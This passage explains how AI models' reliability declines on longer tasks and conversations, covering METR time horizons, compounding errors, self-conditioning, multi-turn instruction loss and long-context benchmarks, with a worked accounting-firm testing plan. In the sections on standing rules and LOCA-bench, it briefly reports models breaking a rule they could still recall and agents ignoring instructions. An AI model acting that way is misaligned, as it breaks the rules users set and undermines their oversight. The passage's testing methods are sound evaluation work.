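METR has since moved towards other tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models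 designed for them useful. Horizons from the new tasks aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

A task's measured length also depends on whom METR times. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times, so a horizon of five hours could correspond to less than an hour of work for someone who knows the code. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they used only tasks that can be scored automatically, and they found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

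Company data from real work give much lower figures than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The tasks, people and scoring all differ from METR's, so these figures don't refute its results, but they are a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon to real work.

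### Why small error rates add up

The simplest explanation for falling success is that longer tasks have more steps. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. As in the earlier example with 27 checkpoints, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 99% per step, a model completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. Setting $p^n$ equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of steps that the model can complete at that rate:

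$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of a perfect 400-row ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 96% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

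The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task because the model never repairs it. The predicted success rate changes considerably without these assumptions. If a model with 99% accuracy notices and fixes half of its errors, it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it makes no errors in half of its sessions and has 98% accuracy in the other half, its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 100 steps 57% of the time. For the same average accuracy, the overall success rate is higher when errors cluster in some sessions than when they are spread evenly.

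### Testing a constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In his proposal, a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. The 50% horizon $h$ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

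A model that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is always $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, whatever the model, so the proposal is easy to test:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
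| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise, but the prediction for Opus 4.5 is more than three times too high. No single row is decisive, because METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and its 80% horizon of 27 minutes comes from a fitted curve whose shape METR chose. But all three predictions are too high, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's ratio implies about three times.

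In OpenAI's figures from real work, success also falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. If success is 46% on tasks of two to four hours, a constant failure rate predicts about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimates 35%.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalization of Ord's:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. When $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and when $k$ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his proposal. A $k$ of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Ord said he was puzzled that the estimated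 $k$ for Opus 4.5 was similar to other models' despite its unusually large gap, and suggested noise might be the reason.

The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. For a task that takes a person 40 hours, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of about 22%, while a curve that assumes a constant failure rate gives 0.3%. Ord reports that the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold doesn't address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues say their data are too limited for confident estimates at very high success rates, such as 95%. Time horizons are therefore not a sound basis for deciding what a model can do unattended.

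### Mixed difficulty and other explanations

A curve that suggests a falling failure rate can arise even when the rate is constant within each task. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that a model that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

Suppose a model has a half-life of 29 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, and that human time doesn't reveal which tasks are which. For a task of length $t$ minutes, its average success rate is

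$$0.4 \times 2^{-t/29} + 0.6 \times 2^{-t/1080}$$

This gives a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, almost exactly METR's values for Opus 4.5. As tasks get longer, the model soon fails nearly all of the harder ones, so the curve then reflects only the easier ones and flattens. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a model's repeated runs at a METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by their calculation assuming independence.

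Faulty tasks have a similar effect. If a tenth of tasks are impossible to pass and the failure rate on the rest is constant, the 80% horizon falls from 0.32 to 0.20 times the 50% horizon. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation between human time and difficulty for models has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so a single smooth curve may misplace an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

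Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell which of these explanations is right from a curve like METR's, however precise it is. When $\beta$ is at most 1, the curve could come from tasks with constant failure rates, or even from tasks with rising ones.

Running each task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within a task, two runs both succeed with probability $(2^{-t/h})^2 = 2^{-2t/h}$, the same as one run on a task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for their average if long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. A tester can therefore plot the single-run success rate and the rate at which two runs both succeed against task length, then measure the horizontal gap between the curves. A gap of more than one doubling of task length suggests that the failure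 rate falls during the task, and a smaller gap suggests that it rises.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a gap clearly larger than one doubling. For the five strongest models in the original release, the gap was clearly smaller when he compared runs from different batches. That suggests a rising failure rate, but in the newer release the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when he used only tasks with measured human times. A smaller gap could also mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than human time does. Zhao's work is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though he says he checked the results himself. He recommends testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors.

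### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues had already run such an experiment on a simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one or more of these words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

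They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Without this rule, one early mistake would make every later answer count as an error.

The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its sessions. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached that point at turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the sessions went on, which violates the first assumption behind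 $p^n$.

The decline could have come from the growing context or from the models' own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when it sees its own earlier ones.

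Size helped with only one of these problems. Very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully prevent this decline, but removing the earlier history reduced it.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns let them handle each turn independently. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, although the planted answers in that test may have clashed with the reasoning beside them.

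Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, while Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, Grok 4 handled 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence that reasoning models are immune to self-conditioning comes from one family, so the immunity might not extend to current agents. If it depended on deleting earlier reasoning, harnesses that preserve reasoning between turns, as the best ARC-AGI-3 setups do, could bring the effect back. Zhao's finding that the failure rate rises is consistent with self-conditioning but doesn't establish it. He also cites newer controlled experiments by Hou and colleagues (2025) and Serval (2026) that directly study errors within a task.

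Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers is very different from real work. Success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. But they also report self-conditioning in three more realistic benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), GAIA (general research questions) and WebShop (online shopping).

### Running a small length test

The accounting firm can adapt this design in an afternoon. A script gives the model a table of 200 customer codes, each with an amount in whole pounds. The script then sends one code per turn, and the model replies with only the new running total. The operation stays the same and only the number of steps changes, so differences in task difficulty can't explain a decline in accuracy.

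1. *Measure a single step.* Ask for one addition in each of several hundred fresh sessions.
2. *Run long sessions.* Generate 50 random sequences of 200 codes and run each in its own session. Switch off code tools, or the test will mostly measure the tool.
3. *Score each step against the total shown just before it.*
4. *Plot the error rate in blocks of 20 steps.* Each block has 1,000 results, enough to tell 1% from 3%. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole sessions, since errors within a session may be related.
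5. *Compare the share of perfect sessions with $p^n$*, using the accuracy from step 1.

If the error rate is 1% for the first 50 steps and 3% for the next 50, only 13% of sessions will reach step 100 without a mistake, compared with the 37% that the single-step test predicts.

The rising line doesn't show the cause, and neither does the fact that sessions with early errors have more errors later, because some sequences may contain harder sums. The firm should therefore write the histories itself. It prepares 400 histories of 100 steps with every total correct, and 400 of the same length in which a fifth of the updates are wrong by a few pounds and later totals build on the wrong figure. The update at step 100 should be correct in both sets. The model then does step 101.

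Suppose it makes 8 errors after the clean histories (2%) and 28 after the seeded ones (7%). The difference of 5 points is more than three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Possible results include:

| Single step | Step 101, clean history | Step 101, seeded history | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% errors | 1% | 1% | Neither length nor earlier errors matter yet, and $p^n$ is a fair guide |
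| 1% errors | 4% | 4% | Length does the damage |
| 1% errors | 1% | 7% | Earlier errors do the damage |
| 1% errors | 4% | 9% | Both contribute |

A model may also notice a planted error, recalculate from the start and give the true total. The scoring rule would count that as a mistake, so the firm should record these replies separately as repairs. The firm should also run the test at the reasoning setting it uses for real work, and note whether the harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

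The firm can use the result to decide how to organize the ledger job. If session length causes the failures, the firm can split the 400 rows into shorter sessions. If earlier errors cause them, correcting a mistake in the chat may not be enough, because the wrong figures stay in the context. Starting a fresh session from a checked file would remove them. Before relying on either change, the firm should repeat the test with actual ledger rows, because a model can go wrong in more ways when matching payments than when adding them up.

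## Testing whether details and instructions survive a long conversation

The model in the adding test had the whole plan from the start, but in a conversation the user often adds requirements along the way and expects the earlier ones to still apply. A model may lose a detail, or it may break a rule it can still recall, and these two failures need different fixes.

### One instruction, split over several turns

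In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models already did fairly well and changed only how they gave the instructions. In one task, the model has to calculate Josh's profit after he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

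A language model first split each instruction into pieces with one requirement each, then reworded them so that the pieces after the first, which states the goal, made sense in any order. To check that no information was missing, the researchers ran each task ten times with the original instruction, ten times with all the pieces together and ten times with the pieces shuffled. They dropped a task if either of the last two scores was below 80% of the first, then reviewed the rest by hand. Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of manual work.

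GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the complete instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation, so it can answer a question if the tested model asks one. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The software scores each answer the tested model gives. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no pieces remain, and the best answer from any turn counts. This scoring favours the split version, since a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one try.

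In the control, the model receives all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. If scores fell there too, the rewording would be the cause.

The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, with ten runs of each task in each version. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
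| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call the right software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarize documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when models got one piece per turn than when they got the original instruction. This is a relative fall, so a drop from 93 to 46 counts as 51%. Models given all the pieces at once kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. A full context window doesn't explain it either, because every task fitted in 20,000 tokens.

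Two smaller experiments help show when the loss occurs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as before on a translation task in which each message added two sentences to translate. The new sentences left the earlier translation unchanged, whereas a new requirement for a database query can change the whole query. So it is probably safer for the bookkeeper to hand over the ledger ten rows at a time than to mention at turn 6 that one transfer may cover several invoices. In the other experiment, Laban and colleagues cut 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces, and both models did much worse with as few as two.

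### Dividing the loss into aptitude and unreliability

For the scores $S$ from repeated runs of one task, Laban and colleagues define aptitude $A$ as the 90th percentile, and unreliability $U$ as the distance between the 90th and the 10th:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is how much worse it does on a bad one. Laban and colleagues average both over all tasks. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude went from 82 to 71 and its unreliability from 14 to 47. They conclude that models mostly become less reliable and only slightly less able.

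That conclusion depends partly on the choice of percentiles. Four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail. Over ten runs, any such task that the model passes two to eight times has an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. If a model drops from ten passes to six, its aptitude stays at 100 and the whole loss appears as unreliability. If it then drops to two, neither number changes, although the success rate has fallen another 40 points. The average fall of 39% doesn't have this problem, so anyone who uses these measures should also report the plain success rate.

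### Why models get lost

The first of four causes that Laban and colleagues propose is that the model answers too early. In the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first gave a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the details it hasn't yet been given, and later messages may contradict those guesses.

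Models also carry their earlier answers into later ones. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the one before, and final answers were 20–300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the correct Python functions were 27% longer.

The third proposed cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies more documents at each turn. At turn 8, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with only 8% for turn 2 and 8% for turn 3.

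Finally, long replies introduce extra assumptions. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest.

All four findings are correlations. For example, a vague or difficult task might cause both an early guess and a low score. The evidence about long replies is somewhat stronger because it comes from comparing runs of the same model on the same task.

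There is more direct evidence that a model's earlier answers do harm. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on tasks of this kind with and without its own earlier replies in the context. Leaving the replies out raised accuracy by 25 points on maths and 57.9 on code. A method that resets the context during the conversation achieved 80% and 84% of those gains, respectively. The gains are probably larger than usual, because the tasks were those the model had most often failed with the full conversation. *MAIGO* (2026), which proposes a training method for the same problem, also identifies "self-contamination from earlier assistant replies" as the main failure. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that here the model's mistakes begin as guesses about missing information.

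### What recaps and restarts recover

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model, on four of the tasks:

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap of them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

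The final recap recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's, while repeating the earlier pieces in every message recovered 31% and 18%. A real user might get less from the final recap, because it also told the model that its previous answers were wrong, and because a user doesn't always know which message will be the last.

Both methods leave the model's wrong answers in the context. A fresh session with all the requirements in one message removes them, and in the control, the two models kept 97% and 98% of their original scores this way. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. The user should read the result first, because if the model has confused invoice 2214 with 2241, the error may carry over into the new session.

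Two simpler measures did little. A line in the system prompt told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask questions, which raised its average from 59.1 to 60.2. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made single-turn answers much more consistent. But unreliability in the split conversations stayed at around 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

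### Newer models and the simulated user

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a fall of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The progress may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the baseline as all the pieces in a single prompt, and against that baseline the original fall was about 36%.

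Other work from 2026 also finds a drop in performance, although its size depends on the setup. *TurnWise* (2026) compared models with their own single-turn performance and found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. That difference may come from the grading rather than the conversation, because the judge model couldn't see tool results from earlier requests and may have treated correctly reused information as unsupported.

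Rewording a question can matter more than it did for Laban and colleagues. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split 750 questions into conversational clues for systems that search documents before answering. For some systems, much of the loss in performance appeared even when all the clues came in one message. Without that single-message control, a tester would have attributed this loss to spreading the clues over several turns.

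A common objection is that the simulated user doesn't behave like a person. It reveals something new at every turn, always finishes the specification, rarely corrects the model and never gives up. Laban and colleagues accept this and call their experiment a stress test. They think it probably understates the problem, since real users also change their minds and misunderstand things. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Real users can also help the model by telling it to wait. The incomplete instructions, at least, are realistic. They cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people who had to convey a full instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

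*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the loss comes from misunderstanding between the user and the model, not from a lack of capability. Having a second model rewrite the user's messages as a complete instruction before the first one acts on them reduces the loss considerably. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the bulleted control had already shown that the models could do the tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) got a similar benefit by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to wait until it had enough information before answering. The model's accuracy on split tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

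### A rule that the model can repeat but doesn't follow

In all these experiments, the user adds requirements to a single task. A standing instruction is different because the model has to keep following it through many unrelated tasks. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces StateTrack-Bench to test this.

Each conversation starts with one rule, for example that all responses must have exactly three bullet points. Several related requests follow, which never repeat the rule but make it harder to keep, for instance by asking for the pros and cons of each approach. The software then runs a forked recall test, which uses two copies of the conversation. In one copy, it sends the next request and checks whether the answer does the task and obeys the rule. In the other, it asks the model to list its current instructions. Because the recall question appears only in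 the second copy, it can't remind the model of the rule before the scored answer.

Zhu and Yuan ran 125 of these tests on each of seven models, at five depths from turn 3 to turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the task and followed the rule in 62.4% of its answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash did both in 100%, the highest. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule when asked. If that figure is right, restoring forgotten text would fix few of the failures.

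The main results, however, provide little evidence about the effect of length. The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini's score fell from 64% to 54%, and each of the other six models changed by at most one test in 25. Gemini accounts for 47 of the 79 failures. In the other 32, the model could state the rule 27 times (84.4%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 93%).

The scoring is another weakness. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the tested models, although Zhu and Yuan write that the judge is never the model under evaluation. They had two other models rescore 200 answers, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0% and 91.5% of them. People who rescored 120 answers agreed with it on 93.3%, and where they disagreed, GPT-5.4 was stricter. Because only 9% of all answers failed, a disagreement rate of nearly 7% could still account for a large share of the failures.

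Some of the numbers also conflict. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall in one table, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89% in another. Gemini's 54% at turn 12 can't be a share of 25 pass-or-fail results.

The 88.6% may also include answers that obeyed the rule but got the task wrong, because the main test counted an answer as a failure if it missed the task, the rule or both. In a smaller check, Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately for 70 answers. Thirty failed, but only 13 of these broke the rule, and the model could state the rule in only 3 of those 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its rule in one of ten tests and Gemini in none, whereas in the main results Gemini had stated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures. In at least one case, Claude obeyed the rule but refused to state it, so models may sometimes have failed to state a rule because they refused, not because they forgot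 it.

A follow-up gives better evidence. It left out Gemini, used software to check whether models followed the rules, and ran to turn 50. Six models followed the rules 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in 7 of 72 tests, though they could still state it each time. But in five of those seven cases, the rule required the model to count something in its own answer. Models can get that wrong in a first reply too, so the long conversation may not have caused those five failures.

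### Twelve facts through 200 turns

Ma and Liu (2025) found almost no forgetting in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, although they had expected it. They gave each model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename. Every later message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of it contradicting the facts, and the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on those facts and rules. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when Ma and Liu ran out of time. A DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200.

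This is good evidence that a model can retain fixed facts through a lot of noise, but the test was easy. GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word in its summaries, so it could copy them from its last reply without having to look back 140 turns. Ma and Liu also point out that the task required very little reasoning.

Such a test is hard to score. When the user wrote, "Actually, let's change the project name to BetaFish", GPT-4o mentioned the original name and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu count this as resisting false information, but a real user may well have wanted the change. Test designers have to decide beforehand which later messages are noise and which are genuine changes.

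Another experiment in the same paper tested single replies. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word analysis, and listed five challenges in AI alignment when asked for at least eight. The model that remembered 12 facts for 142 turns thus failed to follow simple instructions in its first reply. If a model breaks a rule at turn 30, a tester needs results from turn 2 before blaming the length of the conversation.

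### Running a forked test

The accounting firm can combine these designs to test its own sessions:

1. *Plant a detail and a rule.* The detail could be the £12.60 bank charge on invoice 2214, with a different amount in each session so that the model can't guess it. The rule could be "Change no amount until I confirm", which a script can check by comparing the ledger before and after.
2. *Write the turns in between.* They should be ordinary bookkeeping requests that don't repeat the detail or the rule. Some should tempt the model to break it, such as "Please tidy up the March entries."
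3. *Vary the depth.* Send the same final request at turns 2, 10, 30 and 60, and record the number of tokens as well. If a reply at turn 25 repeats the bank charge, the detail is only five turns old at turn 30.
4. *Fork the session.* A fork is the same history sent twice with different last messages. The ledger file needs copying too, or one branch may alter it before the other runs.
5. *Score three things separately*: whether the model did the task, whether it obeyed the rule, and whether it could state the rule. Count a refusal to state the rule as a refusal, and not as forgetting.
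6. *Run some sessions without the rule.* If the model leaves the amounts alone in most of those as well, obedience in the main test is weak evidence that it remembered anything.

With 100 forks at each depth, the firm can distinguish a 95% compliance rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The forks should come from many different conversations.

Suppose the model breaks the rule in 4 of 100 sessions at turn 2, and that turn 30 looks like this:

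| | Obeyed the rule | Broke the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could state it | 78: no remedy needed | 14: enforce the rule or check each answer |
| Couldn't state it | 3: look for refusals and luck | 5: find out whether the rule was still in the input |

The model broke the rule in 19 sessions at turn 30. That rate is 15 points higher than at turn 2, a difference of over three standard errors, so something about the longer session probably matters. If the model had also broken the rule in 19 sessions at turn 2, the firm would need a clearer or better enforced rule, and shorter sessions wouldn't help.

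In the 14 sessions where the model knew the rule and broke it, saving the rule in a notes file wouldn't be enough. The surest remedy is for the harness to keep the ledger read-only until the bookkeeper confirms. For rules about the text of an answer, Zhu and Yuan put a reminder of the active rules at the start of each turn, checked every answer and allowed up to two retries. Together, these steps raised Gemini's score at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4%. Across all the models they tried this on, the reminder alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used about 13% more tokens.

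A reminder can do harm if it isn't updated when the user changes a rule. In 35 tests where the user had cancelled or revised a rule but the reminder still contained the old version, models followed the old version 26 times. They did so once with no reminder and never with an updated one. The firm therefore needs a person or part of the harness to keep the list of rules current.

For the five sessions where the model broke a rule it couldn't state, the firm should check the log to see whether the rule was still in the model's input. If it's missing, the harness or a compaction removed it. If it's there, the firm can restart the session with a checked list of current instructions. In the other three sessions, the model followed a rule it couldn't state. These did no damage, but the model may have obeyed by chance and could fail next time.

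The two branches are separate runs, so the firm should repeat each one several times. For the bank charge, the firm can use the same table with "used the detail" in place of "obeyed the rule", and the recall question can be "What did I tell you about invoice 2214?"

A second, simpler experiment tests how a model handles requirements that arrive gradually. The firm writes the same reconciliation job in three ways: in full, as a bulleted list, and as separate messages. It then runs each version many times. If the success rates are 90%, 85% and 60%, rewording the job lowers the success rate by 5 points, and splitting it across turns lowers it by another 25. Someone should also check the pieces by hand. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that eight people audited 504 split conversations and found that, in many of them, a piece marked as essential only confirmed what a model would assume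 anyway. After repairs and removals, 423 conversations remained.

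## Finding what is lost in long contexts and after summarizing

A model can overlook a detail that is still in its input, or summarizing the input can remove the detail. A tester can check for these problems separately, by lengthening the input to find the first and forcing a summary to find the second.

### What planted-fact tests measure

In the standard test of a long context, called a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide one fact in a large amount of irrelevant text and ask the model for it. The accounting firm could paste "The bank deducted £12.60 from the payment for invoice 2214" into 300 pages of old correspondence and ask how much the bank deducted. Repeating this with the sentence in different places shows whether position matters. An early study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), found that models of the time did best when the relevant material was near the start or end of the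 input.

A model can pass a test of finding one sentence in a long text by looking for a passage that closely resembles the question and copying from it. The answer depends on nothing else in the text. A model that fails is clearly unsuited to long documents, so the test is a reasonable first check. To answer "Which customers' banks deducted more in March than in February?", however, a model would have to find dozens of passages, pair them up and compare them, and no single passage looks like the answer.

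*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 128,000 tokens of input. The model scored 95.1 on recalling planted facts, 58.6 on answering questions from retrieved documents, 13.7 on ranking passages by relevance and 3.1 on writing answers with citations. The tasks use different scoring and some are harder at any length, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who ran only the recall test would have missed the lower scores on the other tasks.

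To isolate the effect of length, the firm can ask its February and March question twice, once with only the relevant rows and once with the whole year's records. The model has to do the same reasoning both times, so a lower score on the second version comes from the extra records.

### The same request with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) applies this idea to agents. In one of its 15 tasks, the agent has to collect a student's final exams from a course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet sorted by start time. The request stays the same while a generator adds more courses, announcements and messages to the simulated website and mailbox. A script measures the size of each version by counting the tokens the agent would need to read. Each task has five random versions at each of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, which makes 75 runs per size.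 Another script checks the finished work, and only complete success counts.

These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
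| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. All seven got much worse as the material grew.

The failed runs are as useful as the scores. One agent had instructions to record results in an existing file without changing the column names, but it never opened the file and made up its own names. Another had to find which of a shop's 200-plus products met certain criteria. It fetched the first page of 100, found no match and stopped. A third correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. In the exam task, an agent used the announcements and ignored the emails. A planted-fact test would catch none of these errors, because in each case the model either had the information or could have fetched it.

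Although the request stays the same, longer versions of the task include more courses and so more exams to enter, and one mistake fails the whole task. The scores therefore don't cleanly isolate the effect of length. If Claude Opus 4.5 made errors at a constant rate per token of material, its score of 96% at 8,000 tokens would fall to $0.96^8$, or 72%, at 64,000 and $0.96^{16}$, or 52%, at 128,000. The actual scores were 65.3% and 34.0%. So the extra work alone could account for much of the decline, although probably not all of it.

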